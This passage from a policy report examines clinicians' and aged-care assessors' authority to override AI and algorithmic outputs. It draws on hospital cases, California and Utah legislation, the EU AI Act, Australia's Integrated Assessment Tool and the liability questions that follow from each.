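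The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI or not, so other changes could have contributed. It also doesn't distinguish lost skill from lost attention. An endoscopist used to the AI drawing a box around each growth may search less carefully without it but might recover within weeks, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The study didn't directly test overriding, but an endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI will presumably also notice fewer of those the AI misses.

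In the Barrett's oesophagus study, endoscopists judged videos with AI and then again without it, and their confidence fell but their accuracy did not. This is weak evidence about the effect of months of routine use, because they had used the tool only briefly and were seeing the same videos a second time. Roser and colleagues themselves note the lack of long-term data. Only one of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and it lasted two weeks.

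Whether the loss matters depends on how often clinicians have to work without the tool and how many of its errors they were catching before. A hospital could find out by switching the tool off in randomly chosen sessions over a year and comparing the results. This would also give clinicians regular practice at working without the tool, but patients in those sessions would lose any benefit from it.

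## The authority to override, and what makes it usable

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

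This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, though it said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. But the protocol had turned the alert into an instruction, so Hart could reject it only by disobeying a colleague.

### Four parts of a right to override

A clinician who disagrees with an output needs four things to override it in practice:

1. Formal authority: the law, the employer's rules and the clinician's licence allow it.
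2. A technical means: the software accepts the change, or the clinician can act without the software.
3. Enough time and information to judge the output.
4. Protection from punishment for a reasonable override.

The main thing Hart lacked was formal authority. He had examined the patient, he knew why fluids were dangerous, and the drip would not start automatically if he refused. But the charge nurse had told him to proceed, and he could not prescribe an alternative. His refusal held off the fluids, but a physician had to order another treatment.

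A clinician can also have the authority to override a tool but no technical means of doing so. In a survey by the union National Nurses United, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (reported in Advisory Board, 2024). Suppose such a nurse thinks a patient with a low risk score is getting worse. She can check on him more often, and nobody will object, but the low score stays in the record, where the next shift may rely on it.

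The survey came from a union that campaigns against many uses of AI in hospitals. Nurses who can't edit a score may still be able to change a patient's care. Hospitals also have a good reason to keep staff from editing scores, because edits would prevent them from comparing the model's predictions with what happened. A better design would show the nurse's own rating next to the model's and let either one trigger a call for help.

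In 2023, UC Davis Health equipped its bone marrow transplant unit with BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said its alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics. Even a nurse with full authority to dismiss such an alert would have little information to base that decision on without going to see the patient.

Clinicians also need enough time to override. Suppose a doctor has to decide on 120 prescription renewals in an hour. The doctor is allowed to reject any of them, the software has a button for it, the full record is one click away, and the clinic never criticises a rejection. But with only 30 seconds for each patient, the doctor will approve most of the renewals without reading them.

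Finally, suppose a hospital ranks its endocrinologists by how often they follow the thyroid tool and uses the ranking when it renews contracts. An endocrinologist who is sure that a nodule is a cyst may have the authority to skip the biopsy, a way to record the decision, and half an hour to compare old scans, but agreeing with the tool is still safer for their career. Less obvious penalties can have the same effect, such as a form that doctors must fill in only when they override the tool.

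### Permission and obligation

A right to override permits a clinician to reject an output, while a duty to override requires the clinician to do so. If Hart was correct about the woman's lungs, he arguably had a duty to refuse. An endocrinologist whose estimate of the chance of cancer is close to the biopsy threshold has only a right, because either choice is reasonable.

A clinician who has a duty to override wrong AI advice but no right to do so is in the worst position, because the employer can punish them for rejecting the advice and the patient can sue them for following it. The duty also has to be narrower than the right, because nobody can recognise every wrong output. It can reasonably cover only the errors that a careful clinician would notice.

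A hospital can also require clinicians to review an output but leave the decision to them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, and says the checks take nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. If half are correct, these alerts are far more accurate than those from the second version of Epic's sepsis model. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, 13% to 26% of the hospital encounters that model flagged involved sepsis. The burden of checking alerts may therefore depend more on how many arrive and how long each takes to check than on their accuracy.

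### Arguments for a broad right

People who are responsible for a decision should be able to control it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in California. Physicians there must provide the care that other reasonably careful physicians would provide in the same circumstances. A doctor who had to follow a tool would be responsible for mistakes they were not allowed to prevent. However, the law could remove this unfairness by holding the hospital or developer responsible instead, so the argument shows that control and responsibility should go together, but not that the clinician must have both.

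Clinicians also have information that tools lack. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Patients on Beebe's unit were at particular risk of bleeding in the brain, and the nurses heard that BioButton could help detect it early. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured.

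This argument is strongest when the clinician can name the missing fact, as Hart could. A hospital might then add that fact to the tool, for example by making the sepsis alert check for dialysis. The argument is weaker when the clinician has only a vague feeling. Beebe and Mitchell both describe sensing from a patient's appearance that the patient was unwell, and such impressions may well contain information. But the endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study often had only a feeling that the tool was wrong, and they kept their own answers almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. A hospital could let a feeling alone justify more care but not less. A nurse worried about a patient with a low score could call the rapid response team at once, but a nurse unconcerned by a high score would have to examine the patient first.

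Overrides can also reveal a tool's faults. If ten nurses refuse to give fluids to dialysis patients after a sepsis alert, the hospital has a reason to change the alert or the protocol. If nobody may refuse, the hospital may learn of the problem only when patients are harmed. To learn from overrides, staff have to record their real reasons and somebody has to read them.

### Arguments for limits

One argument for limiting overrides is that two patients with the same findings should not get different care because different people are on shift. Debating every alert in an emergency would also delay treatment for those who need it. But a protocol can be consistently wrong, for example if it requires fluids without accounting for kidney failure. Adding an exception for dialysis patients would deal with Hart's case and still treat like patients alike, though it would not help with exceptions nobody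 has foreseen.

Overrides can also be unfair. Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 men and 100 women with chest pain for urgent tests, and doctors override ten of the men's flags and 25 of the women's. The doctors' overrides introduce a disparity that wasn't in the tool's advice. But when the tool itself is unfair, overriding it can make care fairer. The California Legislature's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes a 2007 calculator that estimated whether a patient could safely give birth vaginally after a previous caesarean. It predicted less success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white women, and doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result.

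A hospital can find out which problem it has only by counting both the tool's errors and the staff's overrides for each group of patients. A new Californian law, SB 503, covers part of this by requiring developers and the organisations that use their tools to identify, document and reduce certain risks of bias.

The third argument is that overriding can lower accuracy, as it did in the Barrett's oesophagus study. This is a good reason to limit overrides where a hospital's own records show that they do more harm than good. But a ban would prevent the few overrides that rest on a decisive fact, such as the presence of a dialysis catheter. Asking for a specific reason, or a second opinion when there is time, would discourage careless overrides while still permitting ones based on such facts. It would also discourage some good overrides, unless the hospital sometimes asked people to justify accepting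 an output as well.

### Whether clinicians can be the safeguard

In a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues accept that clinicians may need to override AI, but deny that this makes AI safe. They note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. This "clinician in the loop" approach comes from engineering and lets hospitals introduce AI quickly. It also assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

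The legislature's analysis cites a 2023 experiment that supports them. Clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease with the help of chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time unaided and between 76% and 78% with a well-designed model. With a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell to 62%, and telling them how the AI had reached its output did not solve the problem. Clinicians in the British antibiotics trial, however, recognised and ignored wrong recommendations. Clinicians' judgement therefore catches AI errors in some settings but not in others, so patients cannot rely on it as a safeguard.

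Suppose a tool is wrong in 15 of 100 cases and clinicians correct 40% of its errors, so nine errors still reach patients. If better testing before release cut the tool's errors to five, only four would reach patients even if tired clinicians corrected just one. Regulators who count on clinicians to catch errors may feel less need to demand that testing. The example doesn't justify abolishing review, because without it all 15 of the original errors would reach patients, although clinicians would also no longer replace any of the tool's right answers with wrong ones.

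### California's two bills

US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Two of the California bills concerned clinicians' freedom to disagree with AI, and the California Nurses Association sponsored or co-sponsored both.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026. The bill had become much weaker along the way, as a fact sheet from National Nurses United and two analyses by the Medical Board of California show:

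| Version | What it required of hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
|---|---|
| As nurses first proposed it | Do not use AI for work that needs a licensed professional's judgement, including assessments, diagnoses, patient hand-offs and clinical documentation |
| April 23 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on a tool's output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on one |
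| July 2, and the final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an output informs care |

The April version of the bill required professionals to use their judgement, while the final law requires only that they be able to use it. If a doctor approved 40 outputs without reading them, the clinic would have broken the April version's rule but may comply with the final law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the association became neutral on the bill after the amendments.

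The law also forbids these organisations to let AI independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals. According to the official summary reproduced by GovBuddy, the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek injunctions. Under California's usual timetable, AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

How much the law protects will depend on the meaning of "reasonable steps". A hospital whose software prevents doctors from rejecting an order would probably break the law. It is less clear whether a doctor given 30 seconds per patient is able to exercise judgement. A nurse disciplined for a reasonable override could argue that the hospital has not preserved her ability to make one, but the law does not mention punishment.

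In the June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), employers could not retaliate against a worker "based solely on" the worker overriding an AI output or relying on it. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so it did not protect careless overrides. The word "solely" also narrowed the protection, since an employer who cited both an override and a late medication round might have avoided the ban.

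Another section would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in lawsuits that a clinician's failure to override a tool freed them from liability, though they could still have asked the court to assign the clinician part of the blame. The bill originally required hospitals to give staff information about each tool, including a notice that staff may override it. The June amendments removed the notice, and the title of the version the California Legislature sent to Newsom no longer lists the section on information.

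The bill's author, Assembly Member Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers risk blame when they follow bad advice. A coalition that included the California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente and hospital groups replied that the bill was too broad. They said it would burden tools that had worked well for years, such as basic medication alerts, and leave clinicians less time for patients. The University of California estimated that the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly for collecting vendors' data, so the estimate is a poor guide to the final bill's cost. The retaliation rules would have cost the Labor Commissioner more than $300,000 a year.

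The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) also argued that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". This may be true of their formal authority, but it doesn't answer Ortega's complaint about what happens to people who use it.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. His reason, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), was that the bill would have made the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The objection has some force, because a hospital accused of retaliation would usually say it had disciplined the nurse for poor care, and the commissioner would have to judge whether the care was poor. But the legislature could meet the objection by having the nursing or medical board decide that point. Newsom's veto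 message did not discuss the bill's section on lawsuits, so his view of it is unknown.

Newsom vetoed another health care bill, SB 903, on the same day. It would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve routine screening results directly.

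### Utah's definition of meaningful review

AB 1979 protects a clinician's judgement without describing what a proper review involves. The draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026 does describe it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what a tool does before a clinician decides. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

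| Class | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision" | Recommends a thyroid biopsy |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Orders a blood test when a sepsis score passes 60 |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Renews a prescription that no clinician checks |

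Meaningful review means that a licensed provider judges each output for the particular patient before anyone passes it on, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count:

1. Checking only a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. Letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
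5. Review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess the output properly.

Some of these practices are still useful. Checking 50 of 1,000 renewals can show a clinic roughly how often the tool is wrong, but it doesn't help most of the other 950 patients. The fifth exclusion is the most ambitious because it covers reviews that look complete on paper. It will also be the hardest to enforce, because a log can show that a doctor approved 120 renewals in an hour, but the time needed to review each one depends on the drug and the patient.

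The fifth exclusion might even change a tool's class. If a hospital gives its doctors too little time for their approvals to count as meaningful review, a tool it calls assistive could arguably be prescribing "without meaningful review". That would matter because directive and autonomous tools may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The agreement brings regular audits and can reduce fines or give a company time to fix a violation.

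The company Doctronic runs Utah's prescription renewal pilot under such an agreement. Tanner reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. Even so, in April the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot because, it said, renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

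The draft would also require hospitals to write down, for each tool, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. It would bar them from making use of a tool a condition of employment. That ban should protect a nurse who declines to use a tool at all, but it is less clear that it would protect one who uses the tool every day and rejects a single alert.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

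Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the hospital or practice using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

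The Act therefore deals with formal authority, technical means and information more explicitly than AB 1979 does, but it sets no minimum time for a review. It protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, but a doctor who rejects a thyroid flag isn't reporting a breach. The person responsible for oversight doesn't have to be the clinician who sees the patient. If a hospital assigned oversight of its thyroid tool to the head of radiology, an endocrinologist who disagreed with a flag might have to rely on the hospital's own rules for permission to reject it.

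These duties, like the rules on instructions for use, apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, or up to a year later if the European Commission's proposed delay is adopted. Hospitals using diagnostic software therefore still have time to decide who will have this authority.

### What nurses have sought and won

Nurses have campaigned harder than most clinicians for a say over AI. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, told Tech Policy Press that the union's opposition grew out of its long fight against earlier algorithmic tools that employers presented as fixes for nursing shortages.

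Wells and Park (2026) used focus groups to find out which tools nurses encounter, in a study for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. The study, *AI Comes for Nursing*, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She has to work a shift she asked to have off, because she can't find anyone who can override the AI scheduling system. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her while she is with one patient to send her to another. Later she checks AI-generated orders and summaries for errors.

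Susan is a composite character, so her case can't show how common any of this is. But her schedule shows that rules covering only outputs about a particular patient miss software that sets how many nurses work each shift, even though staffing affects how much time nurses have to question an alert. Wells and Park add that nurses often have to work with untested tools and no guidance on who is responsible for errors.

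Hospitals describe a more cooperative process. UCLA Health says a small group of its nurses is testing an AI summary tool and giving feedback to its developer, Epic. The California Hospital Association says hospitals review every AI tool before using it and include the workers who will use it. But Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that hospitals failing to consult nurses and other frontline staff "happens all the time". He staffed his own team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected.

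*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they campaigned for in California in 2026. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Some physicians' groups opposed removing human oversight from Utah's prescription renewals, but the California Medical Association opposed AB 2575. Doctors may see less need for protection against retaliation because they give more of the orders, while a nurse may receive an AI output as an order from someone else.

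A union contract can also give nurses influence before a tool arrives. At UC Davis Health, the nurses' contract allowed Beebe, a union representative, to request a formal discussion with management before the BioButton rollout. The nurses asked whether the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says they got few clear answers. The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says the nurses noticed the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. The contract entitled the nurses to a discussion, but the hospital still decided whether to introduce the device and, later, whether to drop it.

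## Australia's aged care assessments, where assessors cannot override

Older Australians who want government-funded help to stay in their own homes must first have an assessment. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much ongoing support the person can get. Since November 1, 2025, assessors have had to accept that result even when they think it is wrong.

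The tool is a rules-based algorithm that does not learn, and it allocates funding and priority rather than treatment. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the health department insists it is not AI. But assessors can disagree with it for the same reasons that clinicians disagree with AI tools, so the case can show what happens when a government removes the power to override.

### From answers to a funding level

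According to Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, the assessor first enters information about the person's mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. The tool turns these entries into scores and applies rules to place the person in one of eight funding levels of the Support at Home programme. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category.

More detail comes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law. The algorithm considers three things in turn:

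1. What the person can and cannot do.
2. How well the person's needs are already being met, for example by a spouse.
3. "Compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and unmet needs.

The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that the Rules leave out. A regression equation adds up a person's characteristics using weights that usually come from past cases, so the tool depends on data even though it doesn't update itself as new cases arrive.

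### How assessors lost the override

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare, and the software had override buttons. The department changed this in a new edition of the assessment manual, released on October 31, the day before the new aged care law took effect.

Under the new manual, assessors may override the tool only to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or the transition care programme. They may not move a person between levels of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. According to the department's talking points, this follows from the Rules, which prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow a different one. There is no exception for First Nations people, though assessors are supposed to consider using culturally appropriate tests during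 the interview.

The override button still exists, and anyone who uses it has to enter a reason. Assessors lost formal authority, which is one of the four parts of a usable right to override. The department also planned to monitor how often they used the button and to raise improper uses with their employers, although it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

Assessors still use judgement when they fill in the answers. Suppose a woman gets out of her chair on the third attempt. The assessor must decide whether she can stand up without help, and the answer may affect her funding. An assessor who thinks the final level is too low might be tempted to change the answers to make her seem frailer than she is. If assessors could override the level openly, the department would have a written reason to examine. An exaggerated answer would look like a fact about the woman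 and would mislead anyone who later used the data to improve the algorithm.

### The case for a binding result

The department mainly argues that it is fair for people with similar characteristics and needs to get the same funding, whoever assesses them. Funding is also limited. An assessor who sees one person's difficulties at first hand, but not those of people further down the queue, would probably raise funding levels more often than lower them. If thousands of assessors did this, the money would run out sooner and other people would wait longer. Demand is heavy. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

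This is a stronger argument for a binding result than a hospital could make for a thyroid tool, because a funding level is partly a decision about how to share a budget. An extra biopsy for one patient seldom delays another patient's care by much.

The tool ensures consistency only between people with the same answers. Suppose two men can each walk ten metres with a frame. One has had arthritis for years, and the other has motor neurone disease and may be unable to walk by the end of the year. If the tool scored only what they can do today, it would give both men the same level, and an assessor who knew the second man's diagnosis would be right to object. The department could limit the cost of overrides without banning them, for example by requiring a second assessor to agree to any increase.

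### What the tool may miss

People with motor neurone disease have been among the tool's main critics. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups. The association wants investigators to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints.

A petition on Change.org, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes the case of the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner used to be on the third of four support levels and is now on the third of eight, which the petitioner says brings "a fraction of the support". The couple can't afford to make up the difference, so the physiotherapy will have to stop. The case shows how much a person's level matters, but not that the tool assigned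 the wrong one, because an assessor using the new scale might have chosen the same level.

The petition also cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had agreed they needed. Those deaths happened before assessors lost the override in November 2025, so its loss can't have caused them.

An article in Aged Care Insite makes a more technical criticism, that errors compound when the tool combines its tests. The tool includes 11 validated tests, such as tests of memory and mobility, each with its own error rate. The errors might compound in this way. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and any single error put the person in the wrong level, about 43% of people would end up in the wrong level. But assessors use only the tests a person needs, and when a formula adds up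 many scores, a mistake in one may be too small to matter or may cancel out a mistake in another. The article also makes the harder-to-answer objection that no studies show how well the results predict the services people go on to need.

### What the trial tested

The department often cites the 22,002 assessments it used to build the algorithm. To collect data for designing the funding levels, assessors carried these out in a three-month trial that began in April 2023.

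Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department but not the model built from them. It assumed that the model might at first work alongside a person who made the final funding decision, and it called a period without direct effects on funding "prudent". It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker". It also urged the department not to rely solely on the firm's opinions.

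The consultants found that some tests had produced little data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, took each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria. Cognition tests were also rare in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important they were. This gives some support to a concern raised in Aged Care Insite that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive needs. However, the department later revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25.

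According to the trade site Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing was told that nobody trialled the algorithm before its rollout. This seems to contradict the account above, though both can be true. The 2023 trial tried out the questions and gathered data, but it could not have tested the final algorithm under a law that did not yet exist.

The assessments from 2024–25 might be more informative than the trial. If assessors could adjust the results then, and the department kept both the original and adjusted versions, it could find out how often assessors disagreed with the tool and in which direction. An expert panel could then judge which result was right in a sample of those cases.

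### Reviews and urgent cases

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. This leaves objecting to an older person who may be ill or confused and may not know what level to expect, rather than to a trained assessor who may have noticed the problem during the visit. The reviewer may not have much freedom either. If the Rules fix one level for each set of answers, the reviewer can presumably change the level only by finding that an answer was wrong or missing.

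Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 132 (59%) succeeded. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and to see it through. Dividing the 132 successes by all the assessments in the country would not give the error rate either, because many people with a wrong level never complain. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret, since some people may have given up and others may have got what they wanted from a new assessment.

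The priority categories raise a similar problem. The Nationals' *Aged care watchdog confirms Labor's failures hurting older Australians*, a statement by an opposition party, cites evidence to a Senate committee that the algorithm rated 129 of more than 100,000 people as urgent. That is fewer than one in 775, which seems very low for a group that includes people with terminal illnesses, but we can't tell whether it is too low without knowing how many an experienced assessor would have called urgent. In June, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) described a man who died after being given a low priority, and reported that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm.

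### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and said human oversight, transparency and review were essential to protect older people.

On October 26, the Ombudsman published its finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how particular answers led to particular results.

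The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that often wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits based on automated calculations. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

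The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. The two meant different things by the term, since experts could follow the regression equations if they had them, but the department had not published them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on October 6, 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

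The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to change the law so that assessment delegates, the officials who make the formal decisions, can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Its findings concern how the department ran the system. They would hold even if the algorithm were usually right, because anyone given the wrong level needs a way to have it corrected.

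### Whether an override would improve the results

Without error rates, nobody can tell whether restoring the override would make funding levels more accurate overall. If assessors corrected 40% of the tool's wrong levels and wrongly changed 5% of its right ones, overrides would raise accuracy for a tool that was right 80% of the time but slightly lower it for one that was right 90% of the time.

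A person assigned too low a level of support may fall or have to move into a nursing home, while too high a level costs money that could have helped somebody else. An override that assessors could use only for people at serious risk might be worth having even if a general one were not.

A funding level is harder to check than a thyroid flag because no biopsy can show the right level. The department could ask two experienced assessors to visit a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result, then compare the assessors' levels with each other and with the tool's. Frequent disagreement between the assessors would strengthen the case for a uniform rule, while the case for an override would be stronger if they usually agreed with each other but not with the tool. Following the same people for a year would show who had too little care.

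### Parliament and the reviews due in 2027

The dispute reached Parliament in February 2026, when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties later signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. In July, SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that a government concession had not satisfied critics, who said the tool was leaving some people waiting too long.

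Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed it but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost the override. The route's usefulness will depend on what counts as exceptional and on whether an assessor can start a review or the older person has to. The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities. Its report is due in the first half of 2027, and the government has said the report will be published and tabled in Parliament.

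## Who answers for harm after following or overriding AI

Most clinicians are allowed to reject an AI output, so a harmed patient could sue them for following it or for overriding it. But it would be unreasonable to blame an Australian assessor for leaving a funding level unchanged when the law forbids changing it.

### What a patient has to prove

Most lawsuits against clinicians are for negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. In both the United States and Germany, a patient must generally prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

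A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. US courts traditionally set that standard by what other doctors customarily do. According to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Neither test requires a doctor to be right every time. Suppose careful endocrinologists biopsy a nodule only if the chance of cancer is above 10%. One who reasonably estimates the chance at 5% and skips the biopsy has met the standard, even though 1 in 20 such patients has cancer. If the tool's flag raises the chance to 19%, skipping the biopsy is harder to defend without a reason to discount the flag, such as harmless bright spots in the cyst fluid.

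In the US, a lay jury usually decides whether the care was reasonable, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. The standard for reasonable care can also change. If most endocrinologists come to rely on AI flags, ignoring one will look less careful than it does now.

### Right or wrong advice, followed or overridden

Health Imaging reports that Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist at Yale, names three legal routes to compensation. A malpractice claim concerns the clinician's own negligence. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its staff's negligence, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by using a thyroid tool on children when nobody has tested it on them.

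An injured patient would probably have these options:

| | Clinician followed the advice | Clinician overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Usually nobody to sue, unless someone carried out the treatment carelessly | The clinician, for dismissing a correct warning; the hospital, as employer or for allowing too little time to review it |
| Advice was wrong | The clinician, if a careful one would have noticed; the hospital, for choosing or setting up the tool badly; the developer, for a defective product | Usually nobody to sue, unless the clinician's alternative was also careless |

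A clinician who overrides correct AI advice may leave clear evidence of the disagreement. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images. But the patient must still prove that the override caused harm. If an endocrinologist skips a biopsy the AI recommended and another doctor finds a slow-growing thyroid cancer a year later, the delay may not have harmed the patient.

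When a clinician follows wrong AI advice, each possible defendant can blame another. The doctor can say the tool was defective, the developer can say the doctor should have noticed the error, and the hospital can say it bought a reputable product. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that an opaque model makes it hard to find the cause of an error. A patient might never learn whether the fault lay in the training data, the hospital's cut-off or a missing test result.

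### Court cases so far

Richard Anderson heads The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US. He has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). AI may have done more harm than this suggests, because malpractice cases can take years and most settle out of the public record.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over an algorithm-driven screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. By that reasoning, a doctor's freedom to override a tool protects the company that made it. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have limited that protection.

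Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But he was speaking of AI in general, and the article includes no medical case with that result.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

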